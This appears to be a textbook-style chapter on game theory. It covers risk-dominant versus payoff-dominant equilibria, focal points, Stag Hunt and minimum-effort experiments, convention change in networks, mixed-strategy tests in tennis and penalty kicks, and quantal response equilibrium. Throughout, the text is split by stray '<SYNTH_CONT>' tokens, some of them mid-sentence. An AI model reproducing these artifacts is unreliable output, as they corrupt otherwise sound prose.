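Player 1 prefers (B, B) and player 2 prefers (A, A), so neither equilibrium is payoff-dominant. At (A, A), player 1 would lose 5 by deviating and player 2 would lose 6, which gives a product of 30. At (B, B), the losses are 3 and 2, which gives a product of 6. The larger product makes (A, A) risk-dominant. Nash reported that people also tended towards (A, A) in empirical tests, but he gave no details of the tests.

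Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority when it conflicts with risk dominance, because they argued that rational players would trust one another to choose the equilibrium that is best for all of them. In 1995 Harsanyi changed his mind and proposed a theory that relied on risk alone. Both criteria are definitions, and predicting behaviour also requires a mechanism that leads people to one equilibrium or the other. Theorists have found two such mechanisms that favour the risk-dominant equilibrium.

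### Slight uncertainty about payoffs

Suppose a stag is still worth 4 to each hunter if both wait for it, but the hunters are not quite sure what a hare is worth. Each makes a private estimate, which is equally likely to be slightly too high or slightly too low. Before making their estimates, they consider all values from below 0, if the hares are diseased, to above 4 equally likely. Each hunter then thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below their own.

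Anyone whose estimate is above 4 goes for hares, whatever the other hunter does. If a hunter's estimate is exactly 4, the other hunter's estimate has a 50% chance of being higher, in which case the other goes for hares. Waiting for the stag is therefore worth at most 2, while a hare is worth 4. Hares must also be better for someone with a slightly lower estimate, which lowers the cutoff above which everyone goes for hares. Repeating this reasoning lowers the cutoff until it reaches 2, where the stag and the hare are equally attractive.

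At the other end, anyone whose estimate is below 0 waits for the stag. A hunter with an estimate of exactly 0 expects at least 2 from the stag, so this cutoff rises, again until it reaches 2. The hunters therefore wait for the stag if they think a hare is worth less than 2, and go for hares if they think it is worth more. If a hare is worth 3, both go for hares, even if their estimates are accurate to within a hundredth and both can see that they would do better with the stag. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same argument for two people deciding whether to invest.

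van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that this works for two-by-two games in general. As the errors in the players' observations shrink towards zero, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant action. The contrast with common knowledge of the payoffs is sharp, since rationality then rules out neither Stag nor Hare. Morris and Yildiz, in *Crises*, describe the theorem as a classic benchmark and stress that each player has a single rationalizable action whatever they observe.

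The result depends on the kind of uncertainty. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved in 2007 that if the range of possible beliefs is rich enough, any action that is rationalizable under common knowledge becomes the only rationalizable one after some equally slight change in the players' beliefs. Some small doubts would therefore lead both hunters to wait for the stag. Private estimates with independent errors are a natural case, but a modeller who relies on them has to argue that they describe the situation.

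Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the theory in 2004 with groups who chose between a safe option and one that paid only if enough others chose it. In some sessions everyone saw the same value for the risky option, and in others each person saw a private, slightly inaccurate value. In theory this should make a large difference, because only private information leaves a single equilibrium. The differences were small. In both kinds of session people switched options at a cutoff, and with common information the cutoff was further from the theoretical value, toward the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The cutoffs responded to changes in payoffs as the theory predicts. The theory therefore describes roughly when people take the risk, but its explanation, that slight private uncertainty makes them cautious, fits the results less well.

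### Rare mistakes in a population

The other mechanism requires much less reasoning from players. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and independently Young (1993) in *The Evolution of Conventions*, studied populations whose members usually choose a best response to what others have been doing but occasionally do something else. Young's players see only an incomplete record of past play and need no common knowledge. The deviations may be errors, experiments or the choices of newcomers. Blume contrasts these deviations, which people actually make, with the mistakes in tests like Selten's, which players only imagine. Enough deviations at once can move a population from one equilibrium to another.

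If 100 hunters meet in random pairs and all hunt stags, each does best to continue as long as more than three-quarters of the other 99, or at least 75, hunt stags. If 25 hunters switch to hares by mistake, each remaining stag hunter has only 74 others to rely on and does better with hares. As they switch, hares become the better choice for everybody. The equilibrium in which all 100 hunt hares is harder to leave, because Stag becomes a best response only after 75 hunters have switched to it by mistake.

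If each hunter errs independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability of exactly 25 mistakes in a round is $((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)^{50}$ times that of exactly 75. Even with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this factor is about $5 \times 10^{47}$. The population will sometimes leave either equilibrium, but it will spend nearly all its time hunting hares, and this share approaches 100% as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. An equilibrium whose share of time stays positive in this limit is called stochastically stable. In a two-by-two coordination game with a large enough population, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one.

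The prediction can also depend on which mistakes are more likely. James Bergin and Barton Lipman made this criticism, and Weidenholzer describes an example in which people err less often when they are satisfied with the current convention. Suppose that hare hunters err with probability $\varepsilon$ and the better-fed stag hunters with probability $\varepsilon^4$. Leaving (Stag, Stag) takes 25 mistakes, which are together as improbable as 100 mistakes by hare hunters. Leaving (Hare, Hare) takes only 75, so stag hunting is stochastically stable. Blume showed that the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in two-by-two games if everyone can meet everyone else and the probability of a mistake depends only on how much it lowers the person's payoff. Whether satisfied people do err less is an empirical question that can't be answered from the payoffs alone.

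Another difficulty, raised by Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong, is that adding an action nobody would sensibly choose can reverse the prediction. Suppose hunters can also set fire to the forest, which is always worse for them than hunting, and that meeting an arsonist lowers a hare hunter's payoff by 300 more than it lowers a stag hunter's. If 99 people hunt hares and one starts a fire by mistake, the risk of meeting the arsonist makes Stag the best response for everyone else. One mistake is now enough to move the population away from (Hare, Hare), but still not enough to move it away from (Stag, Stag).

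### How long the change takes

A population that starts with the stag may go a very long time before 25 hunters make a mistake at once. If all 100 hunters reconsider every round and each errs with probability 0.1, this happens about once in 77,000 rounds, or once in two centuries if they hunt every day. If the probability is 0.01, it happens about once in $10^{27}$ rounds. In larger populations it takes even longer. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that when everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, history largely determines how people behave. Sweden's drivers kept left until the government intervened, although keeping right was better by both of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria.

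Ellison also showed that the wait can be short if people deal mainly with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each hunts with the person on either side, using the same action with both. A hunter with one neighbour who hunts hares will switch to hares, because half of one's partners hunting stags is too few. So if two adjacent hunters go for hares by mistake, both continue, and the hunters on either side of them join in. The group grows by two each round and takes over the circle in 49 rounds. A group of stag hunters surrounded by hare hunters shrinks from both ends.

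With a 1% chance of error, a given pair of neighbours errs together once in 10,000 rounds on average. A circle of 100 people has 100 such pairs, so the first mistaken pair appears after about 100 rounds, compared with $10^{27}$ rounds for 25 mistakes in the mixed population. The wait does not grow with the number of people, because a larger circle has more places where the change can start. Weidenholzer reports that in large populations local interaction also protects the prediction from the objections about the kind of mistakes and about adding useless actions.

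A population can change equilibrium quickly even when people do not interact in neighbourhoods. In *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, Kreindler and Young (2011) assumed that people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. As more people leave the old convention, leaving it by mistake lowers a person's payoff less and so happens more often, which speeds up the change. When people initially err about 5% of the time, most of the population moves to the risk-dominant equilibrium after roughly 20 to 50 revisions per person, however large the population is. Below a critical error rate, the wait again grows exponentially with the number of people.

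All these models assume that people choose a best response to what others are doing. The result can be different if they instead copy whoever earns the most. Suppose two of the 100 hare hunters go for the stag by mistake and happen to be paired. They earn 4 while everyone else earns 3, so others copy them. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo found that such imitation, with random pairing, leads to the payoff-dominant equilibrium. People can also reach this equilibrium if they are free to move. In some of the models that Weidenholzer surveys, people leave places where neighbours use the safe action and gather where they use the efficient one. Risk dominance therefore predicts well for people who stay where they are and respond cautiously to those around them, but not for every population that learns.

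### Focal points

Payoffs don't determine which equilibrium people reach when two are equally good and equally safe, as when two people must name the same side of a coin. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can still coordinate by looking for an answer that stands out. In his informal sample, 36 of 42 people chose heads. When asked where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York without prior arrangement, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called these answers focal points. They depend on names, history and shared culture, which a table of payoffs doesn't include.

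Perhaps people in such games simply give the answer they like best, and often like the same one. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested this in an experiment published in 1994. They asked 88 people to give any answer they liked to a series of questions, and paid another 90 to give the same answers as an unknown partner. The table lists each group's most common answers.

| Question | Free choice | Trying to match |
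|---|---|---|
| A year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) |
| A number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| A colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| A boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |

People who were trying to match agreed far more often, so shared tastes cannot explain their success. They seem to have looked for a rule that would single out one answer, such as the first number or the current year, and to have expected their partners to look for the same rule. If they had just predicted what others would pick spontaneously, they would have chosen blue and 7.

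Focal points help players coordinate much less when the players prefer different equilibria. In 2008 Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people in Chicago to match a partner by naming either the Sears Tower or the less famous AT&T Building. With equal rewards, about nine in ten named the Sears Tower. In another version, matching on one building gave one partner slightly more, and matching on the other gave the other partner slightly more. A difference of one dollar in a hypothetical hundred reduced the share to about six in ten. Two people playing Bach or Stravinsky can therefore rely less on a composer's fame than two people who don't mind which concert they hear.

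### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Pedro Dal Bó, Guillaume Fréchette and Jeongbin Kim (2021) combined data from eight earlier Stag Hunt experiments with a new one that varied the payoffs systematically. People chose Stag more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose it. More people chose Stag when it required less confidence that the other player would choose it too. Reporting only which equilibrium is risk-dominant therefore omits useful information about how strongly the payoffs favour it.

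Communication before play can lead players to a riskier equilibrium that pays both of them more. Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross (1992) used a game in which one action paid 800 points for certain, while the other paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. Without communication, almost every pair ended up at the safe equilibrium. When both players could first make non-binding announcements of their intentions, about nine in ten pairs reached the better one. When only one player could make an announcement, about half did. A player who takes the safe action in this game gets 800 whatever the other does, and so gains nothing from a false promise. The result is therefore consistent with Aumann's argument about promises, which concerns games where a player does gain from one.

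Larger groups find the efficient equilibrium much harder to reach. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) had groups of 14 to 16 people choose a number from 1 to 7, which one can think of as effort on a joint project. A person's earnings in dollars were

$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest number in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own number}).$$

Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whichever number it is. A person who chose a higher number would pay for wasted effort, and one who chose a lower number would bring down the minimum. If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. But someone who chooses 7 while another person chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

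Of the 107 participants, 31% chose 7 in the first round and only 2% chose 1. After each round, participants learned the lowest number chosen, which fell to 1 in all seven groups within a few rounds. By the tenth round, 72% of participants were choosing 1. When the experimenters made high numbers free, most people chose 7, but once the cost returned, the minimum was again 1. Through repetition, participants learned to expect the equilibrium that was worst for everybody.

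The number of people explains much of this failure. If everyone chooses either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile when there is more than a 50% chance that all the others choose 7 too. A person with one partner needs to be 50% sure of that partner, while a person with 15 others who choose independently needs to be about 95.5% sure of each. Van Huyck and colleagues also had people play in pairs, and most of those who kept the same partner settled on 7.

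Later experiments achieved better coordination by changing the conditions. Roberto Weber (2006) started with pairs, let them coordinate, and slowly added people until the groups had 12 members. Some of these groups kept the minimum well above 1 when newcomers had seen the group's history. Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel (2016) let people choose whom to interact with, and even large groups then reached the highest effort. In early rounds, high-effort players excluded low-effort players, who learned to increase their effort. Theoretical models of people who move between places predict a similar result. The collapse to 1 is therefore typical of large groups that start at full size and cannot choose their partners, and does not show that people are generally unable to coordinate on what is best for them.

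### How conventions form and change in networks

In these experiments people knew that they belonged to a group and often learned what it had done. Conventions such as words usually develop among people who see only what the person they are dealing with does. Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli (2015) recreated this situation online. In each round, two people saw a photograph of the same face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. After seeing each other's answers, they moved on to new partners. Nobody knew how many others were playing or which names were popular overall, and nobody had an incentive to make the whole population agree.

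Whether the population agreed depended on who met whom. In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, a single name spread to nearly everyone within about 25 rounds. The same happened in groups of 48 and 96. When people could meet only a few fixed partners, in a ring or in a random network, several names survived, each common among people who were connected. In Ellison's circle, by contrast, one action takes over everywhere, because it is the better choice even for someone at the boundary between the two actions, with neighbours on both sides. No name has this advantage, so the boundary between two names has no tendency to move in either direction. Local interaction thus speeds up the spread of a risk-dominant convention but can prevent agreement when all conventions are equally good.

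Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Baronchelli (2018) then studied how an established convention can be overturned. They let ten groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name, then added confederates who made up about 15% to 35% of a group and always used a different name. The new name took over in the groups where confederates made up a quarter or more, and the old name survived in the rest. In one case, a single additional confederate made the difference.

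A quarter is much less than the majority that would be needed if people responded to everyone's behaviour at once, but each participant saw only a few recent partners. Someone who met several confederates in a row would switch and then pass the new name on, while the confederates never switched back. In the researchers' model, the critical share depends on how many past meetings people take into account, so it is not always a quarter. Participants also had no stake in either name, and a minority may find it harder to displace a convention that others value.

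James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) studied a norm that gradually became harmful. In their laboratory societies, people's preferences slowly shifted from one option to another, but anyone who switched early was penalized for not matching the rest. A threshold model, in which people switch when the gain outweighs this penalty, correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a society would abandon the old norm. Many societies kept it long after most members would have been better off without it. This happened even when members could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Most societies abandoned the norm when the researchers helped their members reach a shared understanding of the benefits of change.

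## How experienced players behave in experiments and in sport

Groups that play coordination games usually reach some equilibrium, and the question is which one. Games with a single equilibrium are a stricter test of the theory, because the theory then makes only one prediction, which players' behavior may contradict.

### What a fair test requires

An experimenter can choose the payments but not the players' preferences. Paying people according to the payoff table creates the intended game only if they want money and don't care what the others receive. Osborne points out that unless an experiment checks this, it tests two hypotheses at once, and that one of them, selfishness, is not part of game theory. The payments must also depend on the players' choices enough to make careful thought worthwhile, since a flat fee gives people no reason to choose well.

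A Nash equilibrium describes a steady state, so participants in an experiment need experience of the game. If they get it with one fixed partner, they are playing a repeated game, which has different equilibria. Experimenters usually avoid this by having participants play many rounds against changing opponents. Another approach is to describe the game as something familiar, such as a joint project, but participants may then bring habits from real projects with different incentives.

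Deciding when play has settled down is harder. The theory doesn't predict how many rounds that takes, and choices that look constant over ten rounds may still be drifting slowly. No one expects play to match equilibrium exactly, either. A test with little data can miss large departures from equilibrium, while a test with a lot of data can detect departures too small to matter, so the size of a departure is as important as its statistical significance.

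If an experiment meets these requirements and people still don't play an equilibrium, either they are not choosing best responses to their beliefs or their beliefs are wrong. Someone who chooses an action that is worse than some other action whatever their opponents do is not choosing a best response, because no belief could justify the choice. But if a mistaken belief could justify it, the choice alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, so the experimenter has to ask people what they expect their opponents to do.

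### The Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, came close to meeting these requirements. Forty students played the Prisoner's Dilemma 20 times, each time against a new opponent. The order of the matches ensured that nobody's choice could affect the behaviour of anyone they met later. Each player got 800 points if both stayed quiet and 350 if both finked. If only one finked, that player got 1,000 and the other got nothing. The points determined a player's chance of winning a dollar, so that attitudes to risk would not affect their choices.

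Participants chose Quiet 38% of the time in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, when they had some experience, they chose Quiet 22% of the time and Fink 78%. Cooper and colleagues found no statistically significant dependence between rounds within the last ten, but ten rounds are too few to show whether the rate of Quiet would have stayed at 22%.

Participants varied widely around this average. In the last ten rounds, 14 of the 40 participants never chose Quiet, while five chose it more than half the time, one of them in every round. Cooper and colleagues classified these five as altruists and attributed most of the other Quiet choices to mistakes.

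Mistaken beliefs about the opponent cannot explain why a selfish player would choose Quiet, since Fink earns more points whatever the opponent does. Osborne argues that either the players did not choose best responses or their preferences were not the ones in the table. Cooper and colleagues explored the second possibility by supposing that some people get extra satisfaction, measured in points, from cooperating. Finking earns 200 more points than staying quiet against someone who stays quiet, and 350 more against someone who finks. A person whose satisfaction is worth more than 350 points therefore always cooperates, and one whose satisfaction is worth less than 200 never does. For a person between these values, the best action depends on how many others cooperate, so beliefs about opponents matter again, but only because this person's preferences differ from those in the table. If 22% of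 others cooperate, finking gains 317 points on average, so only people who value cooperating at more than that should stay quiet.

Another 30 participants played ten rounds with one partner and then ten with another. They chose Quiet 52% of the time with the first partner and 57% with the second, more than twice the rate among experienced players matched with strangers. In the final rounds, when cooperating could no longer bring a later reward, the rate was 23%. An experiment with fixed partners would therefore have greatly overstated people's willingness to cooperate in a single play.

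Osborne considers the evidence on isolated plays of the Prisoner's Dilemma inconclusive. In two older experiments with very low payments, 50% to 94% of people finked, depending on the payoffs and the design. When people could talk face to face, 29% to 70% did. Some of this variation probably arises because different designs induce different preferences.

### Mixed equilibrium in the laboratory

A mixed equilibrium requires a player's actions to earn equal payoffs, which researchers can check from records of play. If the same people play repeatedly, each choice should also be independent of earlier ones, because an opponent could exploit any pattern.

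Barry O'Neill published the best-known laboratory test in 1987. Two players each choose an ace, a two, a three or a joker. Player 1 wins if both play the joker or if they play different number cards, and player 2 wins otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each plays the joker with probability 0.4 and each number card with probability 0.2. Player 1 then wins 40% of the time, whichever card they play. Attitudes to risk don't matter because the only outcomes are winning and losing. O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each, and the winner of each round received five cents.

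On average, people in player 1's role chose the joker 36% of the time and those in player 2's role 43%, close to the predicted 40%. But James Brown and Robert Rosenthal showed in a 1990 reanalysis that these averages hid large departures by individuals, whose choices often depended on earlier rounds. In one pair, player 2 chose the joker 72% of the time. Player 1 won 83% of the rounds in which they played the joker and 21% of the others, yet played it in only a third of the rounds.

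Each person faced the same opponent throughout and had no contact with the rest of the group, so the equilibrium prediction can't be defended with the mass-action interpretation, which requires only the population as a whole to mix in the equilibrium proportions. The fixed pairs do not change the prediction. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the players cannot reward each other for cooperating, and the only equilibrium of the 105 rounds is to mix independently in the same proportions every round.

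### Tennis serves

Two hours in a laboratory may not be long enough to learn to be unpredictable. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, turned to people who had spent years learning it. They modelled each point in tennis as a game in which the server aims to the receiver's left or right while the receiver guesses which way the ball will go. Their numerical example gives the server's chances of winning the point:

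| Server aims | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 58% | 79% |
| **Right** | 73% | 49% |

In equilibrium, the receiver guesses left two-thirds of the time, and the server wins 65% of points with either serve. If the receiver guessed left only half the time, the server would win 68.5% of points by serving left and 61% by serving right. Equal win rates for the server are therefore evidence that the receiver is mixing correctly, which is useful because recordings show where the server aimed but not what the receiver guessed.

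Walker and Wooders recorded 3,026 first serves from ten important men's matches. They analyzed each player's serves from each side of the court separately, which gave 40 sets. They then applied the same tests to O'Neill's 50 subjects. The table shows how often each prediction failed at the 5% significance level, with the number of failures expected by chance alone in brackets.

| Prediction | O'Neill's subjects | Tennis servers |
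|---|---|---|
| Equal win rates | 10 of 50 (2.5) | 1 of 40 (2) |
| Independence over time | 15 of 50 (2.5) | 5 of 40 (2) |

Overall, servers won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right. They tended to change direction more often than a random process would, as people generally do when they try to produce a random sequence, but this tendency was weaker than in O'Neill's subjects.

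With so few serves, the test of equal win rates could have missed substantial errors. Walker and Wooders estimated that if all receivers in the example above had guessed left half the time, their test would have had only a 58% chance of detecting this.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, removed most of this doubt using 465,262 serves from more than 3,000 matches, recorded by the camera system that checks line calls. They devised a new test because the old one wrongly rejects equilibrium when there are thousands of matches with few serves each. In the same example, the new test would usually detect a difference of less than one percentage point between the win rates for left and right. They found no significant difference for men on either first or second serves.

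The result for women was less clear. The new test has a random element, so Gauriot and colleagues ran it repeatedly on women's first serves, and it rejected equal win rates in about 45% of runs. The departures came from matches against receivers ranked in the lower half of the sample. Against higher-ranked receivers, the servers' win rates were consistent with equilibrium. Gauriot and colleagues suggest that men serve so fast that a man who guesses badly loses too many points to reach the top tournaments, whereas a woman can make up for it later in the rally. If so, the close fit among men is partly due to selection, and does not show that every player learns to mix correctly with enough practice.

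Neither men nor women chose the direction of each serve independently of the last. If a player serves left and right equally often and has just served right, the next serve from the same side of the court should also go right with probability 50%. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that the probability is 42% for a man and 34% for a woman. Higher-ranked men were less predictable than lower-ranked men, but rank made no difference among women.

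### A challenge from the best players

A server who wins equally often in both directions may still not be playing optimally. Suppose a serve wins 70% of points when it repeats the direction of the previous serve and 60% when it changes direction. If all four combinations of previous and current direction are equally common, serves to the left and to the right each win 65% overall, yet the server could do better by always repeating the previous direction.

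Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, looked for opportunities of this kind. They used records compiled by volunteers, counted serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction, and let the chance of winning depend on where earlier serves had gone. For nine of ten pairings of top men, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, they rejected the hypothesis that all directions were equally good. When they ignored earlier serves, as previous researchers had done, they rejected it for only two.

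A small advantage on each point becomes a larger advantage over a game. A player who wins 50% of points on serve wins 50% of service games, but one who wins 55% of points wins 62% of games. Anderson and colleagues calculated that Nadal, who won about 71% of service games against Djokovic, could have won over 90% with the best choice of directions.

This large figure should not be taken literally. It assumes that Djokovic would not notice the change, even though a server following the calculated strategy would always serve the same way in a given situation. The researchers advise players against adopting the strategy for that reason. The figure also relies on a statistical model with 44 estimated quantities for each pairing. The researchers still found gains after allowing for errors in these estimates, and they also found gains from strategies that mix directions and so would be harder to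 detect. The evidence that some directions are better than others is stronger than the evidence for how much anyone could gain from this.

Anderson and colleagues also tried to identify which part of equilibrium fails. For most players, the best fit was a model in which servers try to win each point but misjudge their chances in each direction. Given those misjudgements, the servers chose almost optimally, so the problem seems to be their beliefs rather than their ability to act on them. This is plausible, since a player who has to track how each direction performs after every sequence of earlier serves sees few examples of each.

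The study also weakens the case that changing direction too often violates equilibrium. If a server hits more accurately when repeating a serve, or a receiver returns a familiar serve better, the game changes from one point to the next, and the equilibrium probabilities should change with it. Equilibrium predicts that serve directions are independent across points only if earlier serves have no such effect.

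### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football resembles a tennis serve because the ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to choose a side at about the same moment as the kicker. However, most players take few penalties and rarely face the same goalkeeper twice, so researchers have to combine kicks from different contests.

Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose (2002) studied all 459 penalty kicks taken in the top French and Italian leagues over three years. They tested predictions that should hold even when the data mix different contests. The results confirmed one of these predictions, that kickers aim for the centre more often than goalkeepers stay there. Gauriot and colleagues report that the researchers also tested for equal scoring rates among the 27 kickers with at least five kicks each. They rejected equality at the 10% level for five kickers,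 compared with about three expected by chance. There were too few kicks per player for a strong test of independence over time.

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) collected 1,417 penalty kicks involving 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers, each of whom took part in at least 30. Only two kickers had significantly different scoring rates on the two sides, about as many as chance would produce. The players' choices also showed no dependence on their earlier ones, unlike those of tennis players. Kickers may find it easier not to overcompensate for their last choice because their penalties are often weeks apart, while a tennis player serves again within a minute.

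It is doubtful that this skill carries over to other games. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that professional footballers also played equilibrium strategies in abstract laboratory card games. In 2010, Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not replicate the result, and Wooders argued that the original data did not support it. The steady-state interpretation gives no reason to expect this transfer, because a kicker learns from penalties how goalkeepers behave, and that is little guide to how opponents play a card game.

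### Playing a game for the first time

People who have never played a game have no such experience to guide them. Rosemarie Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 students to choose a number from 0 to 100. In one version, the prize went to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the group's average. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0, because if everyone chose the same higher number, each person would do better by choosing a lower one.

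In the first round the average was about 37, and nobody chose 0. Many choices were near 33, which is the best choice for someone who expects an average of 50, or near 22, which is best for someone who expects the others to choose 33. People seem to have stopped after one or two steps of reasoning. Most of these choices were reasonable responses to inaccurate beliefs. Choosing 0 would have been a mistake, since the winning number was around 24.

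The groups then played three more rounds, learning the result after each. The median choice fell every time, as people responded to what the others had just done, but it had not reached 0 by the fourth round. The equilibrium was a poor guide to first-round choices, but later choices moved towards it.

Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt (2001) studied pairs of similar games, each played once, and found that people's behaviour matched the theory in one game of each pair and contradicted it in the other. One pair used the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two people each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. If the claims are equal, both are paid in full. If they differ, both people receive the lower claim, plus a bonus of $R$ cents for the person who made it and minus a penalty of $R$ cents for the other. Whenever $R$ is above 1, the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, because at any higher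 common claim, each would gain by asking for a cent less. About 80% of people claimed 180 when $R$ was 180, but about 80% claimed 300 when $R$ was 5.

Goeree and Holt tested the prediction that in a mixed equilibrium a player's probabilities depend only on the other player's payoffs. In a version of Matching Pennies, player 1 got 80 cents for a match and 40 for a mismatch, and player 2 got the reverse. Players in each role showed Head 48% of the time, close to the predicted half. Goeree and Holt then raised player 1's payoff for matching on Head to 320 cents. In equilibrium, player 1 should still show Head half the time, while player 2's probability of Head should fall to one-eighth. In the experiment, 96% of the people in player 1's role showed Head, and 16% of those in player 2's role did.

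Both groups chose well on average. Against opponents who show Head 16% of the time, player 1 expects about 85 cents from Head and 74 from Tail. But this pattern could not last among experienced players, because people in player 2's role would learn to show Tail every time. Experience reduces the discrepancy but does not remove it. When Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber (2000) had people play a similar game for many rounds, the players with the large prize still chose the action that could win it about 64% of the time, instead of the equilibrium 50%.

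These games were chosen because they were likely to produce interesting results, so they don't show how well equilibrium predicts first-time play in general. Jian-Qiao Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted people's choices better than leading theories of strategic behaviour. They then modified the network to make it interpretable and found that how well people responded to their beliefs, and how far they reasoned about the other player, depended on the game's complexity. A theory that assumes the same degree of skill in every game, perfect or not, will therefore miss part of the pattern.

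### Quantal response equilibrium

Nash equilibrium treats a mistake that costs a cent like one that costs a hundred dollars, because it rules out both. In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey proposed quantal response equilibrium, in which people make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones. Their beliefs are still correct, in the sense that they know how often others make each mistake. In the most common version, the logit form, player $i$ chooses action $a_i$ with probability

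$$\alpha_i(a_i) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i(a_i,\, \alpha_{-i})}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda U_i(b,\, \alpha_{-i})}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly people respond to differences in payoff. If it is zero, they choose every action equally often. As it grows, they very rarely choose actions whose payoffs are far below the best available, and in the limit their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

The Traveler's Dilemma shows why small mistakes can matter so much. Suppose claims can range from 80 to 200 cents. Raising your claim by a cent earns you a cent if the other person's claim is higher. But if it takes you past the other's claim, you lose the bonus and pay the penalty, a loss of about $2R$. If the other person is equally likely to claim any amount, the chance that a given extra cent takes you past their claim is 1 in 120. With $R = 5$, raising your claim is worthwhile as long as the probability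 that the other's claim is higher exceeds 10/120, so your best claim is about 190. With $R = 80$, the expected loss from each extra cent is 160/120 of a cent, which is more than the most it could earn, so your best claim is 80. When $R$ is small, a little noise in one player's claims therefore gives the other a reason to claim more, and the players' high claims then reinforce each other.

Capra, Goeree, Gomez and Holt (1999) tested this with people who played ten rounds against randomly chosen partners. The Nash equilibrium is 80 for every $R$ in the table. The logit predictions all use the same $\lambda$, about 0.12 for each cent of payoff, which the researchers estimated from the data.

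| $R$ (cents) | Average claim in the final rounds | Logit prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 195 | 183 |
| 10 | 186 | 174 |
| 20 | 119 | 149 |
| 25 | 138 | 133 |
| 50 | 85 | 95 |
| 80 | 81 | 88 |

Nash equilibrium predicts claims almost correctly when $R$ is large but is off by more than a dollar when $R$ is small. With $R = 5$, claims stayed high as people gained experience, so inexperience does not explain the failure. Quantal response equilibrium is far from exact, especially when $R = 20$, but it correctly predicts that behaviour depends on $R$, and roughly how much.

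The main objection to the general theory is that, without restrictions on the mistakes people make, it can reproduce any pattern of choices in a given game, as Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008. For example, it could fit a population that stays quiet 90% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma by assuming that people tend to err in that direction. Sandomirskiy and colleagues note that this criticism applies to the unrestricted theory. Later versions require that people choose an action more often than any action with a lower expected payoff, and that they choose it more often when its payoff rises. Under these requirements, selfish players can't stay quiet more than half the time.

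The logit form satisfies both requirements and leaves only $\lambda$ to choose, so data can contradict it. In the version of Matching Pennies with the 320-cent prize, no value of $\lambda$ makes player 1 show Head more than about 85% of the time, but the observed figure was 96%. With $\lambda$ at about 0.004 per point, the logit form gives exactly the 22% of Quiet choices that Cooper and colleagues observed, but this is no evidence for it, because $\lambda$ can be adjusted to fit that one frequency. The logit form fits the individual records less well. If everyone had stayed quiet with probability 22% in each round, about three of the 40 participants would have finked in all of the last ten rounds, but 14 did. A mix of people who always fink and people who often cooperate can produce the same average as a population in which everyone makes the same mistakes, so a good fit to the average does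 not show that mistakes explain the choices.
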